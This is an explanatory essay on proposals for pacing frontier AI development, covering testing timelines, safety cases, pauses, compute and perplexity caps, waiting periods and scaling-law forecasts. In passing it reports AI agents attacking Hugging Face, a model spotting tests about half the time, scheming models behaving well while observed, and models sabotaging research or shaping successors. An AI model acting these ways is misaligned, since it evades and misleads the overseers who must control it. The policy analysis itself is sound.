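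Writing the list of requirements may be harder. The FAA can specify how much load a wing must bear because engineers know a great deal about how wings fail. *Certified Safe* identifies major challenges for AI that include writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to demonstrate that they are met. It also reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, but that record followed decades of accidents and investigations. Frontier AI has no comparable history, and nobody wants to build one through accidents.

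### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In June 2026 Amodei said the best analogy for AI at its current stage was cars, airplanes or drugs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Of the three, drugs are most like AI in having effects that are hard to foresee, because a chemist often cannot tell from a compound's structure what it will do to a patient.

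One such surprise did much to shape American law on new drugs. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common medicine for strep throat after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. According to *Certified Safe*, nobody had tested it for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

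Today a company first studies a promising compound's toxicity and dosage outside human patients. It then runs several phases of clinical trials, which eventually involve thousands of people, and submits all the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's experts take six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. At each stage the company uses what it learned in the previous one to justify exposing more people to the drug.

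Testing first is a good answer to the claim that nobody can regulate an effect they cannot predict. The FDA can regulate drugs without a theory of which molecules are poisonous, because it requires trials to find out.

The comparison is weaker in several other respects:

- An untested compound harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory. A model can act during a test, as OpenAI's agents did, and a thief who copies its weights can use it without the developer's help.
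- A drug's composition stays the same after approval, and doctors prescribe it mainly for particular diseases at particular doses. A model has no single purpose, and its abilities can grow when someone connects it to new tools.
- A tumor does not shrink because it knows it is in a trial. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell around half the time that it was undergoing a test.
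- A new drug does not help to invent the next one.
- OpenAI announced a successor to Astra less than three months after releasing it. An FDA review alone takes at least twice as long.

People also disagree about which stage of drug development corresponds to a model's release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that developers should be free to push ahead in their laboratories, and that checks should come before a model reaches the market. That argument works only if the danger stays inside the laboratory. A drug company has to apply to the FDA before it first gives a compound to a human volunteer, long before any sale. The equivalent for a model is probably when staff first connect it to real tools and networks, or let it work on its successor. The drug comparison therefore supports earlier checks than Observer proposes.

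### Why the tests moved to an earlier stage

In June, Amodei focused on the release of models. He wanted frontier models to undergo technical testing and auditing, as airplanes do, and their release to be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high standards of safety (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Under a framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month, developers would test their models for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be accountable to a government agency with authority to act on the results.

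According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

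The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's position had hardened by September because companies were increasingly using AI models to help build the next ones and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both dangers arise before release. *Certified Safe* had also argued in 2024 that security has to be in place before training, because the weights of a finished model are valuable to a hostile government whether or not the developer releases it.

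In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Lifland quotes several of them and shows that the checks would now come earlier. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model, and again whenever it began using one internally. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. The company would also publish serious incidents that it attributed to the model.

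Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block the release, internal use or training of any model that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative procedure would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Every frontier company would also have to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Amodei said in his September essay that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

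One of the remaining principles would impose a waiting period before a new model may help to improve later models, whatever the tests showed. The other is closest to an if-then commitment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would stop developers from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. He still rejects a pause on AI development, but this rule would be a conditional pause with the force of law.

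Before training begins, there is no model to test. A regulator can inspect the company's security, its monitoring and its results with earlier models, but it can only estimate what the new model will do, so a check this early requires some foresight. The estimate can be rough, though, because the regulator only has to decide whether the company is ready for the most capable model the run could plausibly produce, and it can correct an error when testing begins.

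Several critics doubt that the principles would hold a company back. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk assessments but does not know how to specify one that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic has already written a framework to satisfy a California law, separate from the policy it actually follows. The major developers already test their models before release, so he thinks a law requiring tests would add little unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

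Lifland supports the assessments, the tests and the evaluators. He expects that arguments over which models to block will be unavoidable, because people know so little about measuring these risks. He would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### How early the alarm has to sound

A threshold at the point of danger is too late if the response takes time. Suppose that the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, that this task length doubles every four months, and that testing a model and putting safeguards in place takes six months. These numbers are hypothetical. The alarm then has to sound six months, or one and a half doublings, before models reach 16 hours:

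alarm level = danger level × 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)

= 16 × 2^(−6/4) ≈ 5.7 hours.

In this example, a model that can do 5.7-hour tasks is itself harmless. Four months later the best models can do 11.3-hour tasks, and two months after that they reach 16 hours, just as the safeguards are ready. The regulator has to stop or slow a developer over a model that has done nothing dangerous, and the developer will probably point this out.

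The alarm level depends heavily on the assumptions. If task length doubles every three months instead of four, the alarm level falls to 4 hours. If the regulator tests only every three months, a model could pass the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The worst-case response time is then nine months, which lowers the alarm level to about 3.4 hours with the original four-month doubling time. The alarm level would have to be lower still to allow for measurement errors.

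The calculation also assumes that progress is smooth. Suppose one model manages five-hour tasks and passes the test, and the next model, a month later, manages 20-hour tasks. This is two doublings, or eight months of progress at the previous rate, in a single step. No model scores between 5.7 and 16 hours, so the alarm comes only when the danger is already present, and the regulator loses the six months of preparation. A smaller jump, from five hours to twelve, would leave the regulator about seven weeks to prepare.

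To keep the full six months even after a fourfold jump, the regulator would have to set the alarm at about 1.4 hours, since a model just below that level could jump to 5.7. That would stop a great many harmless models. The regulator could also forbid any use of a new model until it has passed its tests. A jump does less damage under this rule, because the company can leave the 20-hour model switched off for as long as the safeguards take. But the weights still exist, and someone could steal them. The company also has a strong commercial reason to finish the safeguards quickly, or to argue that it has finished them.

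### The dispute over safety cases

A regulator could ask the company for a safety case instead of relying on a fixed test score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. It helps with unforeseen abilities in one respect, because the company has to explain why the model as a whole is safe rather than just pass a list of tests that someone else thought of.

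In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against making safety cases the main way to slow AI. In the version he criticizes, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

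Westover asks the reader to imagine a magic box that correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would still be a mistake to block only the models the box identified, because a thief could take the company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company had never built one. He also compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still go over, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

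A supporter of testing can answer part of this by lowering the threshold, as in the 16-hour example, and by covering training, internal use and security as well as release. Amodei's principles partly do both, since they cover training, internal use and release, and require security to improve along with capability. Westover's point about brakes then becomes a disagreement about how large the margin should be. He thinks the evidence already justifies slowing down, and his proposals include restricting the use of recent models in AI research.

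Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors will therefore rely on confusing and controversial judgment calls, while the companies have strong reasons to continue. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how demanding the standard could be. One difficulty is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well while it is being observed. Even under assumptions the essay calls very optimistic, a company would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not, to reduce existential risk to 0.25%. If the ratio applies directly to the odds of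 disaster, the risk before that evidence is about 3%. The essay adds that reaching an 80% chance of safety may be much easier than becoming very confident of it.

In principle, weak science should lead to more pauses, because the company carries the burden of proof and no dangerous model gets permission without a convincing case. Westover's prediction therefore depends on auditors giving in to pressure. He lists as a smaller concern that a pause might last too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits. Both failures are possible when the standard is unclear, and which one occurs will depend on who appoints the auditors and what happens to them when they refuse permission.

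Karnofsky would reply that rough methods improve through use, and that waiting for mature ones means accepting a high level of risk in the meantime. Leicht (2026) makes a similar point about law in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He expects policymakers to resort to a flawed mechanism later if nobody works out good ones now. Westover does not want to wait either, and he accepts that risk assessment should inform how fast AI develops, but he objects to making the slowdown depend on assessments that nobody yet knows how to do well.

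### Promises that a company can withdraw

Westover also says it is hard to believe a company that promises to stop once the situation is dangerous. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

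The new condition may seldom hold. According to WPXI, Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had added its own exception in 2025. Rodriguez reports that its revised safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Each company can therefore cite the other as a reason not to stop.

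Supporters of testing can fairly say that this discredits voluntary promises, not the if-then rule. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers, investors and researchers. A law that applies to all of them removes much of this disadvantage, and a company cannot rewrite it as its models approach the threshold. But the law would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which limits how long a stop he could support without an international agreement.

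Companies can also try to weaken a law before it passes. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organization LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's November proposals but doubts that Anthropic will work for them. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the company has supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill was an October industry draft that would have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In the 16-hour example, a regulator with that power could not have acted at 5.7 hours and would have had to wait for most or all of the six months.

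## The argument for limits that do not require foresight

A regulator who has to show that a particular model is dangerous before stopping it may act too late. Some people therefore want limits on all frontier development, regardless of what each model can do. They think that if nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, and the worst harms are permanent, it is safer to restrict every run that might.

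### Stopping without naming the danger

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is the best-known call for a general pause, though no leading laboratory paused. Its signatories said that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the newest systems. They set the limit at an existing model, GPT-4, so they did not have to specify a dangerous ability.

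The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, now makes a more detailed proposal. Lifland, who writes for the group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without falling behind, while their government tried to slow China down.

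Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI models helping them. He expects making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. In the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China stop frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, but adds that existing models could support years of economic growth during the pause. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's chatbots if companies stopped building more powerful ones.

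AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause at short notice by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers. Chips not needed for that would stand idle, so no frontier training could take place. A company could still generate training data before the pause, and its staff could find ways to run existing models more efficiently during it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, without knowing where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls first likening Amodei's call for pacing to slowing to 50 km/h, although in his view the driver needs to stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, he thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

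The comparison explains why ignorance can favor stopping, since a driver who can see less has more reason to brake. But the comparison assumes the canyon is close. Amodei disputes this, at least for careful drivers, because he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this.

A driver can also wait for fog to clear by itself, but people will learn to build AI safely only by doing the research. Some of that research goes better with stronger models, which is the case for a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that models at that stage can also help most with safety work. On this view, an early pause uses up time that would have been more useful for safety research later.

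When the AI Futures Project published its proposals for domestic regulation, some of its members thought aggressively slowing AI development would already be clearly good, and others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. They all wanted aggressive slowing to start at roughly the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for that date ranged from 2027 to 2030.

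The best time to pause is therefore hard to choose without a forecast. But a government that waits for the best time may miss it, because the government may change its mind or experts may not agree that the time has come until it has passed. Someone who distrusts forecasts has a reason to start early and accept that some of the pause will be wasted.

### What piles up during a pause

Critics expect capabilities to jump after a general pause, and the jump could be very large because better methods would accumulate along with chips. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After a three-year pause on training, a company could use eight times as many chips, each doing eight times as much useful work. Its first run could then have 64 times the effective computing power of the last run before the pause.

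A pause that covered research as well as training would reduce this considerably, to an eightfold increase if methods did not improve at all. The government could also lift the restriction in steps. If it let the largest permitted run double every six months, an eightfold increase would take 18 months.

The gradual approach works only if someone still has the power to enforce it when the pause ends. AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could collapse and leave a great deal of unused computing power, or "dry tinder", that could drive very fast progress. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. It considers the problem less serious for a pause in one country, which could not last as long.

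Requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers does not solve the problem, because they could return the same chips to training as soon as the rule ended. The revenue might also pay for more chips. But serving customers would make the pause less costly for the companies, and so perhaps easier to sustain.

### Rivals who carry on

The other common objection is that a pause only helps those who ignore it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, argued that it would be risky and difficult to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Because the cost was falling every year and the number of developers was growing, they thought a ban would need something like worldwide surveillance and might still fail. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a version of the same objection.

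The usual reply is that China would slow down too, because its developers depend on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. Chinese companies can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), copy proven methods, or wait until specialized training data becomes cheaper.

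According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be about 13 or 14 months behind without distillation. The larger figure draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation seems to close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development completely.

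These estimates are rough, since there is little evidence about how much distillation helps. American companies have also begun to hide their models' reasoning from customers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defenses have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. If the defenses keep working, China should fall further behind, which would leave more time for a pause. But the progress China still made would not depend on American models, so it would not slow down when America's did.

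The risk of theft also complicates the objection. AI Futures Project does not believe that American companies can stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models. If these companies race to build superhuman AI, China may obtain it almost immediately. A pause spent on security could therefore give the United States a larger lead at the level of capability where a lead matters most.

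None of this supports a long pause by one country. AI Futures Project says that slowing down at home can gain at most a year or so, whereas Lifland wants many years. The reply therefore supports a temporary American pause, during which companies improve security and diplomats negotiate, but anything longer needs China's agreement.

Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause (the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely) would still apply if every country joined. Häggström rejects the objection about rivals on moral grounds. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

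### Quantities that someone can check early

Pacing requires less agreement than stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that even at a slower pace, progress would still seem fast. A pacing rule needs something to limit. The main proposals use quantities that a developer knows before training, or can measure long before it knows everything the model can do:

| Limit | What it restricts | When someone can measure it | Who would check |
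|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Computing operations in one training run | Before and during the run | A regulator, using records of chips and data centers |
| Cap on research compute | Share of a company's computing power spent on improving its models | Continuously | Auditors inside the company |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts a shared text | During pretraining | Undecided |
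| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | From the end of training | Undecided, though an agency could lengthen the wait |
| Evolving limit | A model's abilities relative to people's | Undecided | Undecided |

### Caps on training compute

A company can calculate the computing power for a run in advance:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

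For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A regulator could compare this total with the cap before the run started. It could also check the company's figures, since a run of this size needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, would ban the development of AI systems above a set compute limit worldwide. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses training compute as a proxy for how much risk a model poses. Because compute is only a proxy, the cap restricts every large run, including many that would have produced nothing dangerous, and allows smaller runs regardless of their purpose. The system for searching for toxic molecules could fall far below any cap designed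 for frontier models.

A company could evade the cap by splitting one training run into several and reporting each separately, or by renting chips in a country without a cap. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If the cap covered only pretraining, the company could move its computing power to reinforcement learning, or to letting the model think for longer when someone uses it.

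Better training methods would weaken the cap even if everyone obeyed it. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved each year, then in three years a company could stay under the cap and train a model that would now take eight times the cap. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities where they were, which would bring more companies and universities under the rule. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that badly designed controls on computing power could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power.

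### Caps on compute for AI research

AI Futures Project proposes restricting how companies divide the computing power they already have. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of that computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities, which includes training, experiments, and running AI models that do research.

The regulator needs to know how companies are using their chips, but it does not need to predict what their research will produce. AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors extensive access inside each company, backed by whistleblower protections and, if the government is willing, harsh penalties.

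A company could cheat by disguising research as ordinary customer use of its model. For example, an outside firm could buy access to the model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy data generated by AI, or to train on what their customers type.

A company could also describe capability research as safety research, and the two often overlap. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would then be paying for research that also helped its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% of computing power and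 raising it once the arrangement works. When it modeled the full proposal, it assumed that the safety work would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would.

Another drawback of a fixed percentage is that it gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. AI Futures Project would prefer to gain that time later, when moving fast is more dangerous and stronger models could help with safety.

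Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which are among his five principles, to compute caps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he would have a qualified agency set the levels, and that his essay does not propose any values. Lifland disagrees with him about the merits of the two approaches. In its earlier proposals, the AI Futures Project argued that a compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, so a hostile government would find it hard to use the rule against a company it disliked. It also argued that violations would be easier to recognize, because they depend only on how much computing power a company used.

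IFP proposes a compromise in which regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would avoid slowing companies before there is evidence of danger, but regulators would again have to decide in advance which activities to watch.

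### A common limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed in a post for OpenAI that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to pass the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Later limits would have further conditions. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

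Pachocki attributes most of AI models' surprising new abilities to better prediction, and he is particularly concerned that models will start to discover better pretraining methods. He thinks a rush of such discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up, even with AI's help. A limit on a model's perplexity would apply whether people or AI had discovered the methods used to train it.

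As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's figures, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki sees this as a reason to have a limit, but it also makes the number hard to choose. The first limit could be set near the perplexity of the most capable model that people can still monitor well. Developers could learn this from existing models, without forecasting what the next one will do.

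Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible. Text is never completely predictable, so log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, and progress will look slower as models approach the floor.

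How strict a limit would be depends on the floor, which is unknown. Suppose a limit stops models from reducing their error from 0.76 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.60, the limit prevents a large improvement, since the reduction would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, it prevents a modest one, since the reduction would remove only about a sixth.

Log-perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability to a text of 1,000 bytes, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. If the first company's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. A limit of 0.90 would stop the first company and let the second continue, although the models predict the text equally well.

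Dividing by bytes instead of tokens fixes this:

bits per byte = total negative logarithm ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2).

Both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mowshowitz reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing a score. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, which was directly comparable with OpenAI's results because Microsoft had access to the same test data and used the same tokenizer. Other companies do not have that test data or use that tokenizer, and bits per byte would still vary with the choice of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores.

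That a perplexity limit omits later training is probably a more serious problem. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, though the larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

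A company could exploit this by keeping its base model just short of the limit and spending more on reinforcement learning. It might also make the base model look worse than it is, for example by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching it afterwards if the shared test consisted of computer code. A perplexity limit would give a company that wanted to continue an incentive to score badly, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model scores too well because it has seen the test beforehand. Auditors would therefore need to look at the training data as well as the score.

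O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that a perplexity score does not show what an AI agent will do with access to real systems. He would rather test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. Those tests would give more direct evidence of danger, but they can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. That is why Pachocki wants a general measure.

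The two kinds of measure can work together, as Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" suggests. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural metric to track and limit in many plans for pacing. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, is unsure it is exactly the right metric but thinks it is better than computing power alone, because it also reflects gains from more efficient methods. Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to publish its scores even if outsiders cannot yet compare them across companies, because changes within one family of models are informative. A regulator could then see early signs that a company's pretraining was speeding up, well before the scores were reliable enough to serve as a legal limit.

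### Waiting periods

Amodei would limit how quickly a company can use one model to build the next. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would keep the cycle of AI building AI from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

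The rule helps when people discover a model's abilities late, because the wait begins when training ends and gives them time to look for those abilities. It does little about a model that is dangerous in itself. A model that could break into well-defended software could do so on the first day of the wait, so other rules would have to cover its use and security.

AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to assist AI research. Companies would then probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders could find problems first. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object, because if they are right,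 the rule would slow development very little.

The simplest way for a company to evade the rule is to dispute what it covers. The company could release many small updates and say that none has "significantly greater" capabilities, or delay declaring that training has finished. It could use the new model to train an older one, which could then do the research. It could also label capability work as safety work, which is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this last criticism of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, because Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check some of this, but would still have to judge the purpose of each project.

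The AI Futures Project has used its own computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time such waits would gain. Lifland gives these medians:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The calculation for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is taking over its own development. Each result is the median of a wide range, and the uncertainty is high.

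In the same model, if a company postpones one pretraining run by six weeks, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is presumably small because research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run can start with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before the company can no longer stop its AI. If each generation brings a 14-day wait and nothing else advances during the waits, the total delay is 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. The assumption that nothing else advances is generous to Anthropic, since people and older models would keep working.

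Lifland welcomes even the 14-day wait, partly because companies would gain practice with the technique, but he wants the legal version to last longer than 90 days. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the power Amodei's plan would give the government. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who would control it. He also fears that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors.

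### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond what people can understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques became more trusted and people became more capable. Companies would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

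A waiting period or a compute cap leaves open where development should eventually stop. Altman and Brockman's proposal raises that question directly, since it would restrict even a model that behaved well in every test. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He expects monitoring and alignment to be the limiting factors in the near term.

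InfoCom reports that OpenAI favors basing the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. But a perplexity score does not show how far a model is ahead of people, and ordinary exams become less useful once a model outperforms everyone who could write or grade them. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor the model, which developers can at least study with the models they have.

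The proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, so it is too early to say how a company might evade them. Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI also accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgment, so companies and regulators could still disagree about whether a model had crossed a limit.

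## How much of a model's ability can be predicted before training

To set a sensible limit on computing power or perplexity, a regulator needs some idea of what a model just inside the limit will be able to do. Developers can predict a model's average error quite precisely before training, but they are much worse at predicting specific abilities, such as whether it will be able to attack a web browser. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of that difficulty comes from the models and how much from the way people score them.

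### Predicting the loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the scale of its training. Researchers fit it to small training runs and use it to predict a large one. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses computing power alone:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the computing power. The developer estimates the constants a, b and c from the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as computing power rises, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes.

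Suppose c is 0.60 and a small run ends with a loss of 1.60, so the avoidable part is 1.00. If every tenfold increase in computing power removes 20% of the avoidable part, a run with 10,000 times as much computing power leaves an avoidable part of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The large model should end with a loss of about 0.60 + 0.41 = 1.01.

OpenAI made such a prediction for GPT-4. It trained small models by the same methods, with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and used them to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. The prediction was highly accurate, though OpenAI made it shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no results from that run.

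The formula holds only while the developer changes the scale and keeps the method the same. A better method gives new constants, which the developer has to estimate from new small runs. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, and Pachocki, in his November post for OpenAI, attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Extrapolating from the older models and their computing power would presumably have missed the part of the fall that came from research.

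OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions. It measured this by the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, on a standard set of programming problems called HumanEval. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before training ended, it registered predictions for GPT-4 based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

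This forecast used a second power law, in which the average of −ln(pass rate) shrinks as computing power grows. A pass rate of 1% gives 4.6, and 50% gives 0.69. Because zero has no logarithm, OpenAI kept only problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore predicts how much better a model will become at something weaker models already do occasionally, but gives no forecast for problems they never solve. The abilities that worry regulators most may start out as things weaker models never do.

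A steady trend can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that scores on some tasks fall as models get larger, then recover. A forecaster who extrapolated from the decline would wrongly predict that scores would keep falling.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plots models' published scores against the computing power used to train them. On many tasks, scores stayed close to the level of random guessing over a wide range of computing power and then rose well above that level.

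Their list of abilities gives the scale at which each one first appeared:

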